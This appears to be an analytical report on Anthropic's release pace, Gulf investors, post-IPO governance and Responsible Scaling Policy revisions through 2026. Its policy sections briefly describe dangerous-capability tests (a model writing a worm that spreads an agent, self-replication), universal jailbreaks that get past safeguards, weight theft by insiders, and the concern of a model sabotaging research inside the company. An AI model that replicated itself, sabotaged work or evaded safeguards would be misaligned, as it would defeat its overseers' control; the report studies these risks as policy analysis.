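| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations) | 9 November 2026 |

The average interval for a year is the number of days from the last release of the previous year to the last release of that year, divided by the number of releases that year. For 2023, the period starts at Claude 1, which is not counted among the releases.

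| Year | Period | Days | Releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 March to 21 November 2023 | 252 | 2 | 126 days |
| 2024 | 21 November 2023 to 22 October 2024 | 336 | 3 | 112 days |
| 2025 | 22 October 2024 to 24 November 2025 | 398 | 5 | 80 days |
| 2026 | 24 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | 350 | 8 | 44 days |

By this count, Anthropic released models almost three times as often in 2026 as in 2023. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a release. If only the first model to carry each new whole or half number counts (1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5), Anthropic was slower in 2026 than in 2023. The interval between releases was 119 days in 2023. The average interval was about 173 days in 2024 (from intervals of 237 and 108 days), 233 days in 2025 (336 and 130) and 179 days in 2026 (253 and 105).

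The stricter count is no more accurate, because Anthropic chooses the version numbers and they don't track the size of the improvement. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, a small step in version number, the score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4% to 49.1% in ten weeks, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). This benchmark tests whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code. In October 2024, Anthropic gave a stronger model the same name as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

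Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, then removed it from its website. Willison (2024) quoted a report in which a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision, while Amodei still planned to release the model but wouldn't give a date. Anthropic never released it under that name, and the next Opus was Opus 4, in May 2025. The release record doesn't show whether the company held the model back out of caution, found it disappointing, or used it internally.

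Release dates are an even worse guide to what Anthropic has already built. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in early April 2026. It released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, in June. Amodei later said, in a remark quoted by the critical blog Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February. The best publicly available models that spring were therefore some months behind the best that existed. OpenAI and Google also test models before releasing them, so their public models also lag behind what they have built, to an unknown extent.

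A launch date doesn't guarantee that customers keep access, either. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an announcement that the company had "restored" access to Fable 5, so access had been interrupted. A new model may also be weaker than it could have been. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI-research abilities in training to keep them at the level of Opus 5.5.

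Each release gives customers a reason to stay with Anthropic and gives rivals something to respond to, so more frequent releases are still a meaningful change for a company that once worried about spurring on its competitors.

### Should Anthropic be at the front?

Anthropic's original reasons for building frontier models were that safety research needs them and that a strong competitor can influence its rivals. It later put more weight on geopolitics. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that a good outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems are built, and hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead". This argument supports an American lead, which the United States already had. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If Anthropic had stayed slightly behind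 OpenAI and Google, that gap would have been about the same.

The commercial reason is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that stayed four months behind the frontier would be competing with equally capable open models that its customers could use for little more than the cost of running them.

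Under the policy Gwern described, Anthropic would have held back each record-setting Claude until a rival matched it. If rivals took as long as they usually take to overtake a leader, each wait would have lasted about seven weeks. This shorter delay might have worked in 2023, when Anthropic's releases were about four months apart. By 2026, the average gap between releases was less than seven weeks, so Anthropic would often have had a successor ready before it could sell the model it was holding back.

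*Anthropic AI made the right call* offers a less obvious defence of Claude 3, which is that a strong competitor would slow OpenAI down by drawing away investment. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors would expect it to earn monopoly profits and would fund it on that basis. With several equal competitors, investors don't know who will win and expect lower prices, so they split their money and OpenAI gets perhaps a third as much. One commenter asked whether this meant that competition produces worse products.

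The argument works only if competition doesn't greatly increase total investment. Investors have since put enormous sums into Anthropic, and OpenAI has also raised plenty of money. OpenAI might have raised even more as a monopolist, but the idea that rivals divide a fixed sum now looks much less plausible.

The critics' case is also weak on whether the Claude 3 release itself did harm. Some observers expected OpenAI to rush out GPT-5 in reply. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, but GPT-5 took another 15 months. Most forum users who answered a poll didn't think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI, but as one participant objected, that didn't make the release acceptable if Anthropic had promised otherwise. The cumulative harm from such releases is clearer. When leads last seven weeks, a laboratory that wants two more months of safety testing has to accept losing its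 place, and every company that keeps trying to take the lead, including Anthropic, adds to that pressure.

Competition explains Anthropic's shift from second-best models to record-setting ones better than safety concerns do. Between 2022 and March 2024, ChatGPT had created a large market, and OpenAI and Google were competing hard for it. Anthropic didn't argue in March 2024 that AI had become less dangerous over that time. It could have defended the change as it had defended releasing the first Claude, by arguing that holding back no longer prevented a race. That spring, people who had believed in the old policy asked the company whether it still applied, and it could have answered them in a paragraph.

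## Why did Anthropic take Gulf money, and what power do investors have over it?

Competing to lead in AI costs more than Anthropic has usually earned. In July 2025, Amodei told his staff that the company would seek some of the money it needed from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. Nine months earlier, he had argued that democracies must control the arrival of powerful AI, and neither country is a democracy. State-backed funds from both have since bought shares, which have risen greatly in value. Anthropic's founders and a trust hold formal power over the company, and no public evidence shows that the funds have any.

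### Saudi money and the FTX shares

Anthropic faced the question of Gulf money in March 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company to repay customers. FTX had paid $500 million in 2021 for about 8% of Anthropic, and the AI boom had more than doubled the value of those shares. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, were interested in buying them. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* relayed a CNBC report of 22 March that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer over national security. The founders could reject buyers but took no part in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

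FTX filed its list of buyers with the bankruptcy court the same day. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, was taking more than half of the sale. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that it would pay nearly $500 million for 16 million shares. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, a fund tied to Abu Dhabi's government.

The founders therefore seem to have accepted a buyer linked to one Gulf monarchy while turning away another. The reports from March 2024 mention only Saudi Arabia, but later accounts suggest a broader refusal. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had ruled out "the region's money" on national security and moral grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Gulf wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". The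 proceeds of the sale went to FTX's estate, so Anthropic gave up no money by excluding a Saudi bidder and received none from the Abu Dhabi buyer.

That October, Amodei published an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies should therefore "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He gave two reasons, quoted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025): authoritarians might otherwise overpower democracies, and they might use AI to abuse people in their own countries. The passage is about who controls AI and doesn't address whether an authoritarian government may own shares in a company that builds it.

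### The memo of 20 July 2025

WIRED obtained the message Amodei posted on Anthropic's internal Slack. He began by saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He did not claim that Anthropic would fail without the money. His argument assumes that Anthropic should be at the frontier, so it gives people who doubt that no reason to support taking the money.

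Amodei then blamed competition, saying that companies were gaining an advantage by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East", which he called a race to the bottom. He summed up the other companies' typical position as "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". (Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.) *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) recounted that Musk, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had accompanied President Trump on a tour of the region that May, and that Anthropic had not. A UAE state-owned investor was already backing OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project. Amodei wanted to make up part of the disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable", so he was judging Anthropic against its rivals rather than a fixed standard.

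Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, but "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He is right, but few critics would defend a principle that extreme. A critic can accept that unpleasant people will buy Claude subscriptions and still object when Anthropic asks an authoritarian government to become a shareholder.

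In the memo, Amodei said that any investment would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors gained no leverage. But he also said that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them "some soft power", which would make further requests harder to resist. Investors don't need a contractual right to have this influence, because a company that expects to need more money next year has a reason to avoid offending the people who may provide it. Amodei was also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things".

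Amodei drew his firmest limit on data centres. Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* reported his argument that it is "dangerous" to hand authoritarian governments key AI hardware. The distinction makes sense because a government with a data centre on its territory has the chips within reach, and perhaps also the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whereas a shareholder gets a claim on future profits. Amodei was happy to sell Claude in the region, which he considered a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use.

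Amodei expected a "comms headache" and complained that the press was "always looking for hypocrisy". Tangermann accused him of "seeing the dollar signs". But Amodei argued that rivals were taking the money and that Anthropic would fall behind if it didn't, which is enough to explain the memo without greed. He didn't claim that Gulf governments had become less dangerous since 2024 or that he had misjudged them. The memo is probably better evidence of his reasoning than a public essay would be, because he was writing to his own employees, though he also had to persuade people who had joined Anthropic for its mission.

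### How much money the frontier takes

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, shows that the company could not have paid for frontier models from its sales when Amodei wrote the memo. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that in the first half of 2025, Anthropic had $1.16 billion in revenue and spent twice that, $2.33 billion, on computing power and infrastructure alone.

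The gap then widened. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported an operating loss of $2.14 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.06 billion for the whole year, so Anthropic lost about $5.9 billion in the second half. The $13 billion it raised that September would have covered losses at that rate for about 13 months. Anthropic plainly needed outside investors, but its losses don't show that it needed investors from the Gulf.

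Revenue rose very quickly in 2026, to $16.3 billion in the first half. The operating loss for the half-year shrank to $693 million, with a profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. The net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but most of it wasn't a cash loss. Some investors hold convertible notes, which are loans they can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for the company. That effect and similar ones made up $72.4 billion of the net loss.

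In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher than in the second, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The company spent about $5 billion on computing in those three months, compared with nearly $9 billion in the previous six.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. The roughly $800 billion of commitments in the October prospectus covers the coming decade, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), and by the time Anthropic priced its shares in November, the reported figure for computing was nearly $900 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, $900 billion is $90 billion a year, so the $100 billion that Amodei thought "truly giant" in 2025 would pay for a little over a year of computing. At the end of October, Anthropic's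 sales were running at $81 billion a year. The spending won't be even, and sales are still growing, but the comparison shows how heavily the company depends on further growth.

### What Qatar and Abu Dhabi bought

About six weeks after the memo, Anthropic announced that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, was a "significant" investor in its latest round. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that the amount QIA invested was not public. The fund's reasons sound commercial. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deal, who said QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in business AI and code generation.

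MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, invested in Anthropic in February 2026. Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate G42 launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, so one of Anthropic's investors is closely tied to a foreign security establishment. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and Musk's xAI.

The table shows the rounds since the memo. Valuations include the money raised.

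| Date | Financing | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf investors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (as a co-leader), QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing and private placement | $107 billion | about $1.5 trillion | MGX |

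Anthropic (2026) wrote that the May figure includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, so the new money came to $50 billion. The announcement names MGX but not QIA, though Darasha reported in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that QIA had taken part and increased its investment. Anthropic's lists of investors are therefore incomplete. No Saudi fund appears in any of them, which fits Anthropic's 2024 position but doesn't prove that the company has kept to it.

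Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which gave MGX a paper gain of roughly $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). An MGX spokesperson described the firm as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors.

Based on that gain, MGX probably owned between 1.5% and 3% of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.76 trillion at that day's closing price, counting stock options and similar securities. If MGX had bought all its shares at February's valuation, a $20 billion gain would mean a stake worth about $27 billion, allowing for the shares Anthropic has issued since. If it had bought them all at May's higher valuation, the stake would be worth about $49 billion. The higher figure is unlikely, because MGX would have had to supply more than half of the new money in May without leading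 the round.

Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the press accounts of its prospectus mention a board seat, a veto or special access to models for MGX or QIA. Private investors often negotiate rights they don't publish, such as regular financial reports, so either investor could still have smaller privileges.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic has two legal features meant to stop investors from forcing it to put profit first. One is its status as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, the company's mission, and the interests of people affected by its conduct. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The status allows directors to accept a loss for the sake of safety without specifying when they must, and a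 board that cared mainly about profit could usually claim to have balanced the three interests.

The other feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023. It is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust can elect a majority of the directors and can also remove them. It doesn't run the company and can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it could replace enough directors to create a board that would.

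Before the listing, Anthropic's seven founders formed a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
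| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

The trust chooses most of the directors. Shareholders elect the rest, but Founder LLC can outvote all other shareholders combined. A majority of the seven founders decides how Founder LLC votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can settle those elections. Outside investors therefore can't elect a director without the founders' agreement.

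The founders also have votes from their own Class A shares. Each has about 1.6% of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven control about 61% of the votes when they agree. Each founder's shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's close. If MGX's estimated stake consists of Class A shares, it carries between 2% and 3.5% of the votes.

Founder LLC's 50.1% of voting rights doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own, and new shares can't dilute it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the arrangement could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors. It protects the founders' control against investors who want to weaken Anthropic's safety work, and also against investors who think the founders are being reckless.

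It is less clear who can change the trust's rules. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Press accounts of the prospectus don't establish whether that provision remained in force after the listing. If it did, and if the founders' new votes count towards the supermajority, no group of investors could weaken the trust without the founders' support, but the founders would need fewer allies to weaken it than before.

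That would seriously limit the trust's independence, since it most needs to check the founders' decisions. The trust has appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A dispute with the founders over a profitable model would test its independence more, but none has become public.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

Anthropic's listing was the largest in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and that its founders sold more than 23 million. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic received about $105 billion of the $107 billion total, and its founders received $2 billion, or roughly $280 million each.

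Public investors gained few votes, but the listing still put pressure on Anthropic because everyone can now see each day how investors judge its decisions. On the second day of trading, the shares fell by about 8.5%, to $88.90, which took nearly $2 billion off the value of each founder's holding. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they wouldn't personally bear most of that loss, but the other 20% is still worth billions. Employees who hold shares also lose money when the price falls, and Anthropic has to keep those employees.

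A low share price also makes raising money more expensive, because the company has to sell a larger stake for each dollar. With commitments approaching $900 billion, Anthropic will probably have to sell shares or borrow again, so investors can influence it by declining to buy, whatever the voting rules are. Amodei described this soft power in the memo, but the market as a whole now has it as well as a few large funds.

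Some of Anthropic's business partners may have more influence over it than any Gulf fund. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. If MGX sold its shares, another investor would buy them, perhaps at a lower price, but Anthropic would need much longer to replace several gigawatts of Amazon's or Google's computing capacity. It also depends on its five largest customers for about a quarter of its revenue.

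### Have the memo's limits held?

Anthropic appears to have kept to the limit on data centres. When it listed its new sources of computing power in May 2026, it named Amazon (up to five gigawatts), Google and Broadcom (another five), and SpaceX's Colossus sites. It mentioned no site in the Gulf. OpenAI, by contrast, is working with G42 and others on a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Outsiders would probably notice if Anthropic joined a project of that size.

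The memo's limit covered data centres that Anthropic builds, but Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies' clouds, which may leave a gap. In November 2025 one of those companies, Microsoft, announced a $15.2 billion investment in the UAE that includes cloud and AI infrastructure. If Microsoft ran Claude on its own machines there, the limit would do less to protect the model's weights, but no public information shows whether Microsoft does this.

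The limit on influence is much harder to check. Amodei worried about repeated investment, and it has happened. QIA took part in three consecutive rounds, and MGX took part in two and then bought more shares at the listing. No known decision by Anthropic looks like a favour to either fund. But soft power would mostly work by making people reluctant to refuse requests or voice criticism, which would leave little evidence. Anthropic could at least publish the terms of the investments, which would show whether they are "purely financial", as Amodei promised.

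The listing should have weakened this kind of influence. In 2025, a few funds could invest enough to matter, and Anthropic had a reason to keep each of them happy. It can now also raise money from the public. If MGX's stake was near the lower estimate, it was probably worth less than a third of what Anthropic raised that November alone. At the upper estimate, it was probably worth less than half.

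### Did taking the money do any harm?

Anthropic's best defence is that refusing would have protected almost nobody. MGX also put money into OpenAI and xAI, so the UAE would have owned part of the AI industry anyway. Shares in Anthropic gave Abu Dhabi no chips and no known control over models. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and if extra capital helps it keep up with them, the money may have made the industry slightly safer. Anthropic also kept its restriction on hardware that a government could seize, where the danger was greatest.

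But any laboratory could use most of this defence. Each can say that the Gulf will invest in its rivals if it refuses, and each can believe that it is the responsible one. The race to the top was supposed to break that pattern, but here Anthropic moved towards its rivals' practice instead of drawing them towards a stricter one. Amodei wrote that the industry had failed to prevent the race "at the collective level" and that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company". He may be right, but he is also admitting that the race to the top didn't work in this case.

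Critics can also question the distinction between money and hardware, because MGX could sell its Anthropic shares and use the profit to pay for the kind of data centre that Amodei thought dangerous. MGX invests in AI infrastructure as well as laboratories, and one of its founding firms is building the cluster in Abu Dhabi. The objection is correct in principle but matters less in practice, because MGX has other sources of money and plans to invest mostly in the United States. It raised $49 billion from global investors in July 2026 and plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, so money from Anthropic is unlikely to determine whether Abu Dhabi can afford chips.

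The clearest harm is to Anthropic's credibility. Amodei argues publicly that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, but his company has made one such state about $20 billion richer on paper. People who already distrust him now have a good example. The voting structure makes it unlikely that Gulf investors will take control, but it doesn't remove that inconsistency.

Judged by the four questions, accepting the money was not a sacrifice. It brought Anthropic capital, and OpenAI and xAI made the same choice. The funding rounds are public, but people outside the company learned Amodei's reasons only because somebody leaked them. Anthropic gave up nothing at the time by being cautious in 2024, and it relaxed its attitude to the Gulf once the region's money became useful.

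Anthropic's refusal to build data centres in the Gulf is better evidence of safety concern. Rivals chose differently, outsiders can largely check the refusal, and it has lasted for 16 months while Anthropic's need for computing power grew enormously. However, it is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. It found many gigawatts elsewhere, and a purely commercial company might also prefer American sites if it worried about theft or export rules. The refusal would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had turned down a specific Gulf offer while it was short of chips, but no such offer has become public.

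Amodei justified taking the money by saying Anthropic needed it, but by November 2026 that justification was much weaker. Investors wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling in its listing. In an offering like that, a company and its banks decide who receives shares, so Anthropic could have given MGX's portion to someone else. Instead, MGX came out of the listing with a larger stake. Anthropic couldn't have stopped MGX from buying more shares on the open market afterwards.

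## What did the Responsible Scaling Policy require before 2026, and did it change any decision?

Anthropic's limits on dangerous models were public and much more detailed than the limits on Gulf investment that Amodei set in a private message to staff. The company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, revised it three times, and then rewrote it in February 2026. The policy led Anthropic to put stronger safeguards around Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025, but it probably never stopped a training run or held back a finished model for long.

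### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy dealt only with catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic borrowed this approach from biology laboratories, which follow stricter rules when they handle more dangerous germs.

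| Level | Abilities | Safeguards in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be much use (Claude 2) | Protection against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that non-state hackers are unlikely to beat and that makes theft expensive for states; testing by experts who fail to get seriously dangerous help |
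| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic committed itself to four steps.

1. Test each model for dangerous abilities, both during training and at least every three months.
2. Use the results to decide which level the model had reached.
3. Apply that level's safeguards. The security measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained the model any further, and the deployment measures before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff.
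4. Pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

The tests needed a safety margin because a model can improve a lot between tests. Anthropic measured this improvement in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would need to reach the same performance without better training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger a warning at 100. A model that passes a test at 99 units must be tested again by 396 units. That second test would trigger the warning while the model is still about a third below the danger point.

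For autonomy, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a simple computer worm that spreads a language-model agent to poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the policy's warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

If a test triggered a warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training could resume only once Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger threshold, the company had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

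In bold on its second page, the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

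This was a strict policy for a company to impose on itself, but Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the rules but didn't need the Trust's consent, and nobody outside the company could enforce them.

### Three revisions

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Version 2.1 (2025) followed on 31 March 2025, and Anthropic issued version 2.2 on 14 May. The table gives the main changes and their effect on Anthropic's duties.

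| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is safely below each danger threshold, and otherwise treat it as having crossed | Tightened, though harder to check than a fixed test |
| 2.0 | New threshold for models that can automate AI research | Tightened |
| 2.0 | Written reports on abilities and safeguards, a yearly outside review of compliance, and a ban on contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns | Tightened |
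| 2.0 | Early signs of self-replication prompt more tests and preparation but no longer require ASL-3 | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Time between full tests rises from three months to six, and the sixfold margin disappears | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Anthropic may use temporary safeguards when the required ones aren't ready | Loosened |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 security no longer covers state hackers who specifically target Anthropic | Loosened |
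| 2.0 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | Loosened |
| 2.1 | New threshold for models that substantially help a state's weapons programme | Tightened |
| 2.1 | Separate thresholds for automating a junior researcher and for greatly speeding up AI progress | Clarified |
| 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level in advance | Loosened |
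| 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers employees who can get access to the weights | Loosened |

Anthropic would dispute some of these labels. It described the change on state hackers as a clarification of who was "in and out of scope", but the change reduced the protection required. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that states couldn't steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. Under version 2.0, it no longer had to defend against a government that chose Anthropic as its target and devised a new attack.

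The rule on temporary safeguards made it easier to avoid a delay. Under the 2023 policy, if security measures were missing, Anthropic had to stop training first and do the analysis afterwards, and nobody could use an ASL-3 model until its deployment measures were ready. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a quicker substitute if it gave "the same level of assurance". If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it said these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It also still had to pause the training of any equally capable or stronger model until it met the ASL-3 security standard. The change does no harm if the substitutes really are as good, but two executives judge whether they are, and one of them runs the company that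 would lose money from a delay.

The clause about rivals reversed Anthropic's 2023 position that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Anthropic had allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, it allowed one if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, concluded that the clause made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

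Version 2.0 also dropped the promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause, and its list of changes didn't include this. Two years later, Anthropic's computing costs were largely fixed, so a long pause would have been very expensive.

Some of the loosening followed Anthropic's failures to comply. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses it admitted in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin.

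Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for models as weak as those of 2024. It relaxed the requirements it had missed on test timing and the safety margin. It said the three-month deadline made teams test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that nobody could yet predict a margin precisely. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes also show that a numerical limit in a voluntary policy does little to constrain a company that finds it hard to meet.

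### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 because it thought any definition would soon be out of date. It promised to define the level before it trained an ASL-3 model. The promise mattered because without it, the company could have reached ASL-3 before deciding what would count as ASL-4. It would then have been setting the limit for a model it had already built and wanted to sell.

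Version 2.0 moved the deadline but did not include this in its list of changes. Anthropic now had to check a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, and those thresholds were still "forthcoming". In March 2025, the company openly dropped the general promise. It explained in the changelog at the back of the policy that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its shorter online summary of the revision, Anthropic calls the updates minor and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

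Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on which of two readings of the 2023 policy we use. In the policy's list of commitments, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 *evaluations*, meaning the abilities it would look for and the tests for them. By that standard, it had done a good part of the work by March 2025. One threshold was whether a model could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. The new thresholds were in place 52 days before Anthropic released Opus 4, though it may have begun training the model earlier.

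In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define "ASL-4", a promise readers would naturally take to include the safeguards. Version 2.1 required ASL-4 protection for the most dangerous abilities but left the details to "a future update". Williams and Freund found that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined" before Anthropic abandoned them in 2026.

Anthropic kept a weaker duty to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Its point about discrete levels is sound, since a model can be excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking. But it could have addressed that by promising to define the next threshold and its safeguards separately for each kind of danger. Its change instead let it develop an ASL-3 model without deciding how to protect a more dangerous one.

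### The insider footnote

ASL-3 security is mainly meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. A thief can cheaply retrain the model to ignore its safety training and run it without any filters.

Until May 2025, the standard required Anthropic to guard against model theft by its own employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, rewrote the footnote containing that exception. The standard no longer covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, though these employees were in the best position to steal a model.

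Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At this level, it most feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the overall risk. At the relevant threshold for automated AI research, it worried more about a model sabotaging work inside the company than about someone stealing the model.

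The argument about sabotage is convincing, but the argument about weapons has a gap. If an employee copied the weights and posted them online, anyone could use the model without safeguards. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it couldn't undo such a leak. A leak may be very unlikely, because the thief would risk prison and would need a strong motive. But Anthropic's reasoning depends on that probability being low, and it published no estimate of it.

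The change concerned what Anthropic had to demonstrate, and its actual protection may have been better than that. In October 2024 the company planned to require approval from several people before anyone could access the weights, and to hire outside experts to simulate insider attacks. Even so, version 2.2 loosened the standard eight days before Anthropic first had to meet it. The changelog doesn't address whether the company could have met the old wording.

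### Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same day. In 2023 it had said these requirements might become binding "in the next year or two", and they took effect 20 months later.

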